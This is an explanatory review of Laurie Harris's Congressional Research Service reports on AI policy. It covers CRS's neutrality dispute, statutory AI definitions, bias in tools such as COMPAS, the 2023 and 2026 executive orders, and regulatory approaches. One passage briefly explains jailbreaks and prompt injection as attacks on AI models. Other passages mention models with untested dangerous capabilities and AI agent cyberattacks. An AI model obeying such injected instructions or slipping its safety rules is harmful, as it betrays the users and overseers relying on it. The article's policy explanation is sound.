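# Laurie A. Harris's Congressional Research Service reports on AI policy

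## Who is Laurie Harris, and what is a CRS report?

Laurie A. Harris is an analyst in science and technology policy at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan staff at the Library of Congress that does research for members and committees of the US Congress. Since at least 2017, Harris has written or co-written many of the general explanations of artificial intelligence (AI) that Congress receives. They cover what the technology is, what people hope and fear it will do, which laws already apply and what Congress could do next.

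The reports often refer to each two-year Congress by its number. The 118th sat from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th followed it. They also often refer to executive orders (E.O.s), which are a president's written directions to federal agencies. A later president can revoke them.

### What Congress asks of CRS

CRS began in 1914 as a reference desk. For more than fifty years its staff mainly supplied facts and publications and passed on other people's research, according to its own history (Congressional Research Service, 2011). In 1970 Congress gave the office its present name and told it to do more analysis of its own.

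The law governing CRS requires it to work "without partisan bias" and requires the Librarian of Congress to give it "complete research independence". When a committee asks, CRS must help it judge whether a bill should pass, estimate the bill's probable results and compare other ways of achieving them. CRS also summarizes bills and, at the start of each Congress, gives committees a list of subjects they might usefully study. It may also write in anticipation of requests, which is the legal basis for general overviews like Harris's.

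Only members of Congress and their staff can make requests to CRS. A first-term member of the minority party has the same claim on an analyst's time as a senior member of the majority.

### Confidential memoranda and published reports

Much of what CRS analysts write never becomes public. A congressional office can ask for a memorandum on a specific question, and CRS will not disclose the request. "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS," its director, Karen Donfried, told members at a June 2026 hearing of the Committee on House Administration. Under a 2015 policy that the Federation of American Scientists published, analysts may neither confirm nor deny that CRS wrote a memorandum, even after the member who requested it has released it.

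CRS writes its reports for Congress as a whole, but for decades it left their release to members. In 2007 Daniel Mulhollan, then the director, defended that practice in a memorandum that the Federation of American Scientists obtained. He feared that direct publication would put CRS between members and their constituents and weaken the constitutional protection of its confidential work. He also feared that analysts might start to write for the public instead of for Congress.

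Congress overrode those objections in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2018 (P.L. 115-141), signed on March 23 of that year. The act gave the Library until September 18 to open a public website, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Release of CRS Reports*, a set of answers for congressional staff. It requires the Library to publish finished written products that are open to all of Congress. It exempts material that answers a request for confidential analysis, as the text in First Branch Forecast's *Transparency Provisions Inside the FY18 Appropriations Law* (2018) shows.

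Much of CRS's work is not public. In fiscal year 2024 the agency issued about 1,000 new reports and 2,500 confidential memoranda, and answered 75,000 custom requests in all, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an article in the newsletter First Branch Forecast. Any memoranda on AI that Harris has written for particular offices would also be confidential, so the public record shows Harris's general explanations but little of the advice individual members might have received.

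CRS publishes in several formats. Full-length CRS Reports have numbers beginning with R and can run from several pages to more than a hundred; Harris's 2021 overview has 47 pages. In Focus briefs, numbered with IF, are two or three pages long. CRS also publishes short Insights, Legal Sidebars by its attorneys, infographics, videos and podcasts. In a standard disclaimer, CRS warns the public not to rely on a report for anything beyond understanding what CRS has told Congress.

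### How the ban on recommendations shapes the prose

According to the Congressional Research Service history, CRS "makes no legislative or other policy recommendations to Congress". This ban is not in the statute, which has CRS help committees judge the "advisability" of proposals. An analyst who follows both has to give committees the information they need to judge a proposal without recommending a decision.

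Harris's earliest AI brief on the public record, the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), already has this style. It attributes the case for more investment to "those who support wider development and use of AI" and presents proposals conditionally. If Congress wishes to expand federal research, "options could include" direct funding, wider sharing of federal data, prize competitions or tax incentives. Harris does not rank these options or estimate their costs.

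The librarian Price (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted the summary of the 2021 overview for a library news site. In the summary, "some stakeholders" want to slow AI down, while "others" want the government to support it broadly. The summary doesn't identify either group or show how large each is or how good its evidence is. In the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Harris alone, "other analysts" object that regulation and innovation need not be opposed.

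Harris's reports still contain some judgment. In the 2017 brief, she wrote without attribution that coordination between agencies "will likely be an important mechanism" for federal work on AI. Choosing which options to list is also a judgment. Attributing a claim doesn't make it safe to rely on. In the same brief, Harris wrote that general AI, meaning systems capable across a range of cognitive tasks, was unlikely for decades "according to most analysts", but she didn't identify those analysts or explain how they reached that view.

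### The dispute over neutrality

Former CRS analysts have criticized this way of writing for two decades, and Louis Fisher has made the fullest case. Fisher worked at CRS from 1970 to 2006 and was its senior specialist in the separation of powers. In *Statement by Louis Fisher for the Committee on House Administration*, Fisher (2019) recalled that for 33 years no manager objected when he stated expert opinions, including positions for and against particular bills. In late 2003, he published a journal article criticizing how Congress and the president had decided on war in Iraq. One of Mulhollan's legal advisers told Fisher he had broken a policy of "neutrality", a word he had never heard applied to CRS work. Mulhollan admonished him in writing in January 2004.

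A second clash followed two years later, according to GovExec's *Muzzling a Researcher* (2006). Fisher told a reporter that Congress and the courts had deferred too much to the executive branch on whistleblowers, and his supervisor responded with a critical memo. In March 2006 the Library moved him to its law library.

Fisher argues that Congress created CRS in 1970 to get expert analysis, and that an analyst who finds one side of a question stronger has a duty to tell Congress so. His best example is a 1992 estimate by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that a presidential power to veto single spending items could have saved up to $70 billion over six years. Fisher went through the same data and put the figure at $2 to 3 billion at most. The head of the auditing office then conceded that the savings could have been "close to zero". An analyst who had only reported the $70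 billion estimate alongside some critics' doubts would have left Congress with a badly wrong number.

Kevin Kosar, another former analyst, described the same pressure in the R Street Institute's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service*, writing that staff felt pushed to frame everything as "some say this, and some say that". Kosar had signed a January 2018 staff memorandum warning that CRS was acting as a "neutral compiler of facts and opinions" on some contentious topics. According to First Branch Forecast, the president of the CRS staff union testified in 2019 that reviewers had told some analysts to focus only on what others had said.

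CRS replies that it needs the trust of people on both sides. Its policy on outside work, *Outside Speaking and Writing* (2004), warns that an analyst with a reputation for taking one side could make the whole agency "suspect" to people on the other, leaving CRS "ineffective at best, and useless at worst". Senior officials denied that they had punished Fisher wrongly and said they were protecting the agency's reputation for objectivity, according to a *Wall Street Journal* excerpt in History News Network's *Expert on Congress's Power Claims He Was Muzzled for Faulting Bush*.

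Their worry had some basis. In a February 2006 letter quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2006), House Intelligence Committee chair Pete Hoekstra accused CRS of bias in its memoranda on warrantless surveillance. Congress had also shown that it was willing to close a research agency when it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

But the surveillance episode also supports the critics. One of those memoranda concluded that Congress was unlikely to have authorized the program, and CRS treated the work as exemplary, according to a court declaration by Richard Grimmett, a former analyst. The Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service* describes the declaration, in which Grimmett argued that the law forbids partisan bias but does not require neutrality. A later case points the other way. In 2012 CRS withdrew a report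 on tax policy after some members disliked its conclusions, then reissued it with the same conclusions in softer language.

The critics seem right that CRS can tell Congress which evidence is stronger without recommending a bill. It is harder to establish how often CRS reviewers have removed such judgments, since most of the testimony comes from former analysts and the union, and none of it concerns Harris or AI. The practice of attributing views to others in Harris's reports is therefore good evidence of CRS's house style, but readers can infer little from it about what Harris thinks or whether anyone cut a conclusion.

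### Harris's publications on AI

CRS keeps a public list of its AI products. Harris and Rachael D. Roan, a senior research librarian at CRS, compiled the April 2026 version, *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris and Roan, 2026). The table lists Harris's main written works by year and compares two editions of the CRS list, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), updated on February 12 of that year, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated on November 20.

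| Year | Work | Harris's role | On February 2025 list | On November 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Two-page overview of AI (IF10608) | Sole author | No | No |
| 2019 | Deepfakes and national security (IF11333) | Co-author | Yes | No |
| 2021 | Full overview of AI (R46795) | Sole author | Yes | No |
| 2023 | Generative AI and data privacy (R47569) | Co-author, with Ling Zhu | Yes | Yes |
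| 2023 | Brief on generative AI (IF12426) | Sole author | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | Overview of AI for the 118th Congress (R47644) | Sole author | Yes | No |
| 2023 | Highlights of the 2023 executive order on AI (R47843) | Co-author | Yes | No |
| 2024 | Directory of CRS's AI experts (R48262) | Coordinator | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 | AI taxonomy, an infographic (IG10077) | First-named of several authors | No | Yes |
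| 2025 | Competition and generative AI (IF12968) | Co-author, with Clare Y. Cho and Ling Zhu | No | Yes |
| 2025 | Approaches to regulating AI (R48555) | Sole author | No | Yes |
| 2025 | The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (IF13051) | Sole author | No | Yes |
| 2026 | The federal government and the AI company Anthropic (IF13217) | First-named of several authors | No | Yes |

Harris also appears with colleagues in all four of her videos on the November 2026 list. Two cover AI policy in general, one covers competition, and one covers police use of facial recognition technology, which compares face images to identify people.

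The directory Harris coordinates tells staff which CRS analyst or attorney to call about a given AI question, so many requests start there. Harris began it in 2024, and in February 2025 CRS had it withdrawn from the federal program that supplies government documents to libraries, according to a library's catalog record for Harris (2024), *Artificial intelligence*. CRS still refers congressional readers to it.

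The largest change between the two lists is the loss of Harris's general overviews of the field, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Both were on the February 2025 list, but by November 2026 CRS had dropped them and listed no newer full-length overview by Harris. The current list includes the taxonomy, the 2025 report on regulation and dozens of specialized products by other analysts, on subjects from data centers to chatbot companions. CRS gives no reason for the omissions, but it calls the list a selection, so leaving out a report doesn't necessarily mean CRS has disowned it. The omission of the executive order analysis is easier to explain, because President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and CRS had marked the analysis accordingly the next month.

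The little public evidence of who uses Harris's reports comes mostly from libraries and archives. Price announced the 2021 overview to librarians within a week of its publication. Digital Government Hub, an online resource library, lists the same report, and the National Security Archive at George Washington University holds a copy of the 2017 brief, *Overview of Artificial Intelligence*. None of these shows a court, a journalist or a member of Congress relying on Harris's work. The lack of evidence about Congress is hard to interpret, because CRS keeps its dealings with members confidential and an aide who reads a report before a hearing has no need to cite it.

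## How do the overviews explain AI and its risks to Congress?

Harris's overviews of AI for Congress ran to two pages in 2017, more than 40 in 2021 and about a dozen in 2023, but their opening description of AI barely changed. The 2017 brief describes AI as computer systems that "work and react in ways commonly thought to require intelligence", and both later overviews repeat the phrase. That description is adequate for a briefing, but a law needs a more precise definition.

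### Defining AI in a statute

Harris explains in the 2021 overview that a legal definition of AI has to be broad enough that the law still applies as the technology changes, but narrow enough that companies and agencies can tell whether the law binds them. Harris's example of the difficulty is robotic process automation, software that does repetitive office work. Some people call it AI because it does what office workers used to do, while others object that it never learns. A statute covering any automation of human work would cover a simple payroll script, but one that required learning would exclude TurboTax, which Harris uses elsewhere in the report as an example of AI. Harris doesn't settle whether process automation is AI, but the report's examples of agencies using AI include a NASA trial in which it handled 86% of human resources transactions without a person.

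Congress first defined AI in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. That definition drew on a textbook scheme of four possible goals for AI systems: to think like a human, act like a human, think rationally or act rationally. Harris points out that real systems don't always fit just one of the four.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 instead defines AI by what it does. Under the act, an AI system is a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for a given set of human-defined objectives. It perceives an environment, turns its perceptions into models through automated analysis, and uses the models to formulate options for information or action.

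Within four years, in March 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, added "content" to the outputs in its own definition of AI, partly in response to generative AI. The OECD definition also covers "implicit" objectives, and the US statute mentions neither. Harris prints the two definitions together in the 2025 report on regulation but doesn't compare them. A lawyer could still argue that the statute covers a chatbot's answer as a prediction or recommendation, but a definition meant to last shouldn't need that argument so soon. Federal law also contains other definitions, including one for a "foundational artificial intelligence model", and states write their own. Harris notes that Congress could supply a common definition.

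Harris calls the 2020 act "arguably" the most expansive federal law on AI. It organizes and funds research but gives no agency broad power to regulate AI. The act set up a White House office, a committee to coordinate agencies and an outside advisory committee. It also directed the National Science Foundation to support a network of research institutes, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write the voluntary risk framework it published in January 2023.

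Successive reports show that some of the work the act ordered moved slowly. One example is a study of AI's effects on American workers, which Harris described in 2021 as due in a little over two years. It was still under way in August 2023 and came out in November 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT.

### The three waves and the warning about hype

For the history of the field, Harris borrowed a scheme from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. DARPA divides AI into three waves:

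- **Handcrafted knowledge.** Engineers write rules for a narrow problem. TurboTax can apply the tax rules it contains but can't learn a new one.
- **Statistical learning.** Engineers train models on large amounts of data. The models are powerful overall but can fail in individual cases, especially when the data are skewed.
- **Contextual adaptation.** Systems build explanatory models of the world and adapt to situations they haven't met before.

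In the 2017 brief, Harris described contextual adaptation as "moving towards general AI". By 2021 Harris had dropped that phrase and used explainable AI as the example, meaning research on systems that can give people reasons for their decisions. DARPA's scheme of waves fits large language models, the systems behind chatbots, poorly. These models came from scaling up statistical learning, yet they can do arithmetic and programming that lay outside their original training. They have some of the adaptability DARPA expected from contextual adaptation, but they lack the ability to explain their decisions. Harris left the waves out of the 2023 overview.

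In a passage on hype, the 2021 overview cites Google co-founder Sergey Brin's announcement of a "new spring in artificial intelligence". Harris responds that AI systems could still do only narrowly defined tasks and could fail after small changes to their inputs. Elsewhere, Harris cites reviews that found no clear improvement in some kinds of algorithm between 2010 and 2019. Harris also quotes an expert, identified in the footnote as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thought the worst danger was that people would trust AI "too much" without knowing its limits. Mitchell mentions worries about "superintelligent" AI but sets them aside, and the overview doesn't return to the subject.

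But the report also cites an analysis by OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. According to that analysis, the computing power used to train certain AI systems had been doubling about every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years before then. The figure appears in a passage on researchers' access to data and computers, where it supports a case for funding universities. Harris didn't connect it to how soon AI might become more capable. By 2025, Harris was crediting much of the improvement in generative AI to larger models, more data and more computing power.

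### The four issues of 2021

The second half of the 2021 overview covers four issues for Congress: the workforce, international competition and research funding, technical standards, and ethics and bias.

On jobs, Harris cites a journalist's survey of 19 studies. The studies estimated that between 1.8 million and 1 billion jobs would be lost and between 1 million and 890 million created. Some covered one country and others the world, and their target dates ran from 2016 to 2035. The journalist concluded that there were "about as many predictions as there are experts". Harris adds that many studies group AI with robots and other automation. Research that tried to isolate AI's effects had begun to find that well-paid office workers might be the most exposed, whereas earlier research on automation had identified low-wage manual workers. Harris's options for Congress therefore start with better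 labor data. They also cover the shortage of specialists. One firm estimated in 2019 that the United States had 144,000 AI-related job openings and about 26,000 people looking for such work.

The spending figures are hard to compare. Harris gives the Defense Department's AI research budget for fiscal year 2020 as $5.0 billion in one place and, after writing "as previously noted", as about $4 billion in another. Two years later, in the 2023 overview, Harris reports that the department's unclassified AI investments grew to about $1.1 billion in fiscal year 2023. These numbers come from different sources and probably count different things, but a reader comparing them would think that military spending on AI had collapsed. Harris does warn that comparisons between countries are unreliable, and reports an estimate that China's government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, well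 below the tens of billions that others had suggested.

Technical standards are agreed ways of building, measuring and testing a technology. In the United States, private bodies mostly write them by consensus, with NIST taking part, while in China state agencies write them. Harris reports American concerns that standards developed under Chinese leadership could shut US companies out of markets and spread China's approach to surveillance and privacy abroad. NIST was unsure whether the science was ready for standards on ethical questions.

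The pages on ethics and bias are the most instructive in the report because Harris shows how both sides of a dispute can be right about the numbers. The COMPAS software scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime within two years. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica called it biased because it wrongly labeled a disproportionate number of Black defendants as high risk. The developers replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Harris cites research showing that a tool can't meet every standard of fairness when reoffending rates differ between groups.

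Harris doesn't give the arithmetic, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose a tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. In a group of 100 where 50 will reoffend, it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. Those 10 are 20% of the 50 people who won't reoffend. In a group of 100 where 20 will reoffend, it flags 20 people, four of them wrongly. Those four are 5% of the 80 who won't reoffend. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with more reoffending. Congress can choose which kind of equality to require, but no programmer can deliver both while the reoffending rates differ and the tool makes mistakes.

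Harris finds bias entering at several points:

- **The data.** Past lending or hiring records can contain racial discrimination, and a dataset may underrepresent some groups. Training can also make a bias worse: models trained on two image collections that showed gender bias in activities such as cooking amplified it.
- **Stand-ins for race or sex.** COMPAS uses arrest history, which partly reflects how heavily police patrol a neighborhood.
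- **Sabotage.** Someone could manipulate the training data on purpose.
- **The user.** People may trust a computer's answer over their own judgment, which researchers call automation bias.

More openness could help, but Harris reports that it has drawbacks too. Publishing a model's parameters may not explain how it works, and too much detail could let people game the model or could discourage companies from licensing their software. One proposed compromise is for outside auditors to examine the software in confidence and publish their results. Another possible response Harris lists is to give people a way to contest decisions made with AI in areas such as criminal justice and health care.

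### What generative AI changed

Harris wrote the 2023 overview nine months after the release of ChatGPT. It refers readers back to the 2021 report for the four issues and adds generative AI and three sectors: health care, education and national security. Harris chose these sectors because the new tools had made them more pressing and because federal officials had asked for a better understanding of each.

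In health care, Congress's auditors had identified AI tools for diagnosing five diseases or groups of diseases, but few clinics had adopted them. Harris notes that a flawed system in wide use could injure many patients. In education, some teachers used chatbots to plan lessons while some school systems blocked them, and software for detecting AI-written text made mistakes. The Defense Department had more than 685 active AI projects, according to the national security pages.

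Harris ends by asking Congress how it could regulate AI in a way that supports innovation and limits harm. Harris also asks whether existing federal bodies are enough or AI needs a new agency, and whether the government should help universities and small companies get the resources they need for research. In the first question, Harris assumes that Congress wants to support innovation, which most members probably do.

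The Congressional Research Service has revised Harris's two-page brief, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, several times. The version dated June 9, 2023 warns about invented facts, bias and lost jobs. The April 2025 update keeps these warnings and adds a paragraph on security. The new paragraph explains jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in harmless-looking text. The update also covers reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps and, Harris writes, "still frequently make mistakes".

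A smaller edit matters more for safety. In 2023 Harris wrote that these models had a "capability overhang", which the August overview defined as abilities that researchers had not yet found or thought to test for. The 2025 brief uses the term "emergent abilities" instead, meaning unexpected ones that appear as models grow. This change mostly removes the older term's warning that a model could pass its tests and still have dangerous skills nobody had looked for.

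### How Harris counted the bills

Journalists and lobbyists often cite the number of AI bills as a sign of how seriously Congress takes the subject. According to the 2023 overview, Harris counted these bills by searching Congress.gov, the official database of legislation, and excluding those that only mentioned AI in passing.

| | 117th Congress | 118th Congress, to June 23, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bills found by the search | 235 | 94 |
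| Mainly about AI | 34 | 22 |
| With some provision on AI | 41 | 18 |
| Total in the summary | "at least 75" | "at least 40" |
| Identical or nearly identical bills in that total | 25 | 18 |
| Enacted | 6 | 0 |

The second step removed about two-thirds of the results for the 117th Congress. The totals still include duplicates, which are common because members often introduce the same bill in the House and the Senate. Harris doesn't explain whether the 25 are extra copies or include the originals, so the 75 bills could represent 50 to about 62 separate proposals. Harris is sensible to say "at least," since a bill on "automated decision systems" might never use the search terms.

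Small changes in the counting rules can change the total considerably. In the June 2023 brief, Harris wrote that members of the 118th Congress had introduced "at least 50" AI-related bills. The overview's count, from a search two weeks later, was only "at least 40". The brief doesn't explain its method, but "AI-related" was probably a broader criterion than the overview's.

The 2025 report on regulation uses another set of bills, the hundreds since the 115th Congress began in 2017 that contain the term "artificial intelligence". Fewer than 30 of them had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were AI provisions inside spending or defense bills. The low number is evidence that Congress had legislated little on AI, but a success rate calculated from it would depend heavily on which bills were included in the total. The count also gives a one-line provision the same weight as the 2020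 act.

### General AI, alignment and catastrophic risk

Both full overviews put bias first in their main list of problems, followed by AI's inability to explain its decisions and researchers' lack of access to data. Job losses come soon after, and privacy appears mainly in the passages on particular sectors. Harris had good reason to lead with harms that were already happening and that existing laws partly covered. She gave much less space to more speculative dangers.

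The 2017 forecast that general AI was unlikely for decades became "a decade or longer" in the 2021 overview. Neither forecast cited a source. In the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Harris and colleagues describe general-purpose models used for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic first released one of its models to only about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By the 2021 overview's own definition, which requires only intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks, general AI arrived in closer to five years than ten, though people with a stricter definition would disagree.

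The 2023 overview has no forecast. In it, Harris writes about "general-purpose AI", which means only that developers can adapt one model to many tasks.

That report's one stark warning comes at the end of the national security pages, where Harris quotes testimony that AI poses "grave security challenges" that the country is unprepared for, including new cyber weapons and "the design of advanced biological weapons". The footnote attributes the testimony to Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, who had appeared before a Senate committee that March. Harris does not return to the warning in the report's closing questions.

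The 2023 overview doesn't mention two public warnings from that spring. In March an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May many leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Both came early enough to include, since Harris covers a White House announcement from July 21. The summary of the 2021 overview had mentioned unnamed people who wanted to slow AI down, although the body of that report never discusses them. The 2023 overview leaves the point out, even though such people were easy to identify by then.

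The overviews left out the dispute over warnings that AI could cause extinction. That was a real gap, whether or not the warnings were right, because members of Congress were hearing them from the people who built these systems, and a neutral account of such a dispute is the kind of help CRS exists to provide. An overview could have reported both the warnings and the view of many researchers that they were exaggerated.

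The 2025 report on regulation goes a little further. Harris writes in one sentence that making AI systems "align with human goals and values" remains an unsolved technical challenge, citing a World Economic Forum article, but doesn't explain why it is hard or what could happen if it fails. Harris also quotes a Stanford University report that mentions existential risk and argues that governments can't wait for perfect information before they act. Near the end, Harris mentions experts' fear of a "race to the bottom", in which competition leads developers to build unsafe systems.

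Other CRS analysts have covered some specific dangers. Harris and Roan's November 2026 list of CRS products includes briefs on biosecurity and on cyberattacks by AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. None of the listed titles mentions alignment.

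## What ways of regulating AI do the reports set out?

Two of Harris's reports deal mainly with regulation. One outlines President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. The other, from 2025, compares ways that Congress and foreign governments could regulate AI.

### The 2023 order in eight tables

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, from easing visas for AI specialists to screening orders for synthetic DNA. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024), Harris and Chris Jaikaran, a cybersecurity specialist at CRS, sort the tasks into eight tables, one for each policy area. Each row lists a requirement, the agencies responsible, the due date, the section of the order and sometimes a short note.

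| Policy area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 27 | Reports from developers of large models |
| Innovation and competition | 21 | A pilot program to share computing resources with researchers |
| Worker support | 4 | A report on AI and the labor market |
| Bias and civil rights | 9 | Guidance on AI in housing decisions |
| Consumer protection | 9 | A program to track clinical errors involving AI |
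| Privacy | 6 | Guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies |
| Federal use of AI | 29 | A chief AI officer in each major agency |
| International leadership | 6 | A plan for promoting global AI standards |
| Total | 111 | |

Harris and Jaikaran write that the tables list only requirements with explicit deliverables and due dates, but 11 of the 111 rows have no date. Tasks for independent regulators appear in the text below the tables because the order only encouraged those agencies to act.

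Most rows list tasks for agencies, but section 4.2(a) also leads to a direct duty on AI companies. The section gave the Department of Commerce until January 28, 2024, 90 days after the signing, to require two kinds of report. Companies developing powerful "dual-use" models, which could also threaten national security, had to report on "model training, testing, and data ownership". Anyone acquiring, building or holding a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

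The row's note cites the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, as the legal basis. It doesn't explain which power in the act allows the government to demand these reports, a point that critics of the order disputed. "Data ownership" is also a loose paraphrase of the order, which required companies to report who owned and held a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it) and how they protected those weights.

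Section 4.2(b), in the next row, required Commerce to define which models and clusters the duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The advantage of a compute threshold like this is that a company can estimate the computation before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

According to the row's note, the threshold is above "most models in use". Its footnote cites researchers who put it above every model trained by then, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just below. But the research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, only a fifth of the threshold. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Harris doesn't mention this lower threshold in either report, though it was the order's most direct attempt to cover models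 that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The tables would have helped a congressional aide find out what each agency had to do and by when. They don't cover whether a requirement was wise, what it would cost or whether the agency had the staff to meet it. About 30 of the deadlines had passed by the April 2024 update, but the tables don't record which ones agencies met. The update's introduction differs from the November 2023 version (Harris and Jaikaran 2023) mainly in reporting that White House guidance on agencies' use of AI had gone from draft to final.

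Harris and Jaikaran list the Justice Department's report on AI in criminal justice, under section 7.1(b), as due on "October 29, 2023 (365 days)". This is clearly a misprint, because it is the day before the date of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The correct date is October 29, 2024, as in the other 365-day rows.

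### From required reports to voluntary tests

The duty to report lasted less than a year. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring regular reports, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. Three days later he signed E.O. 14179, which made it policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

Revoking the old order didn't automatically undo everything agencies had done under it. E.O. 14179 directed officials to review that work and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, according to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile. In July 2025 the White House released an AI action plan and three more orders on data center permits, "woke AI" in government and exports of American AI, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial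 Intelligence*.

In E.O. 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, the administration returned to the most powerful models. The Congressional Research Service's two-page brief *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the order. It is unclear whether Harris worked on the brief, because the product list compiled by Harris and Roan credits it to "Chris Jaikaran et al." without naming the others.

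E.O. 14409 asks developers to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Agencies had until August 1, 2026 to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, to be used to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also creates a clearinghouse for information on AI-related software flaws and threats. According to the brief, the order continues a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack.

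The 2023 order made reporting compulsory and used training computation as a proxy for danger. The 2026 order provides for testing models directly for one danger, but companies can choose whether to take part. Testing is the better measure because training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but the government can't test a model it has no access to. The brief warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or 30 days is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers, and that the order provides no new money. It asks whether Congress should keep the voluntary approach or require tests before release.

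Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the order as a turn toward caution after the administration had left companies relatively unrestricted. That seems right compared with early 2025. The government now envisions better tests than it did under E.O. 14110, but it has less power to require them.

### Three targets for regulation

In the June 2025 report on regulation, Harris groups federal approaches by whether they regulate AI technology itself, its use across all sectors, or its use within one sector.

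The reporting duty in E.O. 14110 regulated the technology itself, as would the AI Disclosure Act of 2023, a bill requiring a disclaimer on anything generative AI produces. Harris writes that this approach can make oversight more targeted but may be too rigid for technology that changes quickly. The order's compute threshold illustrates the rigidity. By May 2025, xAI's Grok-3 had passed 10^26 operations and many models had passed 10^25. The order was aimed at future models, so this is not in itself a flaw. But a fixed number covers more models as computing gets cheaper, and it can miss a dangerous model whose developer found a more efficient way to train it.

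The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill from the 118th Congress, would have regulated the use of AI across sectors. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to make large companies assess automated systems that affect decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The bill didn't ban any use, but companies would have had to try to reduce any harm they found, and the FTC would have published some of the results. The bill covered automated decisions of any kind, so it didn't have to define AI.

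Critics objected that the bill left out small companies, even though many of them sell software to state and local governments. Harris suggests that Congress could apply the same rules to every company and give smaller ones technical or financial help.

Harris's examples of sector-specific regulation include two finance bills. The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act would set up a task force, and the AI PLAN Act would require a strategy against financial crimes that use AI. Neither bill would directly regulate banks or software companies.

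Harris gives a drawback for each approach except the sector-specific one. An obvious drawback of that approach is that the same chatbot can give medical, legal and financial advice in one conversation, while each regulator is responsible for only part of it. The omission matters because a bipartisan House task force had endorsed sector-specific regulation in December 2024, so members of Congress were especially likely to want to know its weaknesses.

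### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU AI Act is Harris's main example of risk-based regulation. It bans a few uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It allows high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a school place, if the system passes an assessment before sale and the provider keeps monitoring it afterwards. The provider must also use good data and document how the system works. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and make AI-generated images, audio and video identifiable. The Act sets no requirements for spam filters or AI-enabled video games.

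The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risks", which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was already above it.

Harris reports that some critics of the EU's AI Act wanted stronger protection for fundamental rights, while others objected to compliance costs and delays in bringing products to market. Meta and Apple withheld some AI products from Europe, citing uncertainty about its rules. Supporters replied that one European law is easier to follow than a different one in each member state, and that compliance could help companies show that their products are trustworthy.

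Several of Harris's details on the Act were wrong or have dated:

- Harris wrote that most transparency duties, such as those for chatbots, would start in August 2025. The Act as adopted gave August 2026. The August 2025 date was for general-purpose models.
- Harris gave August 2026 as the start for all high-risk systems. The Act already allowed AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2027.
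- A 2026 amendment has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review covered it in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
- Harris put the lowest tier of fines at €7.5 million or 1.5% of worldwide turnover. The percentage in the Act is 1%.

Britain had no general AI law when Harris wrote. In 2023 its government set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. It asked regulators to apply them with the powers they already had. Harris calls this approach sector-specific, but also quotes an analysis that calls it a "cross-sector framework". Both descriptions fit, because each regulator enforces the same principles in its own area.

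Many expected the Labour government elected in 2024 to regulate AI more. Harris mentions a House of Lords bill that would create an AI Authority, but does not say that it was a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

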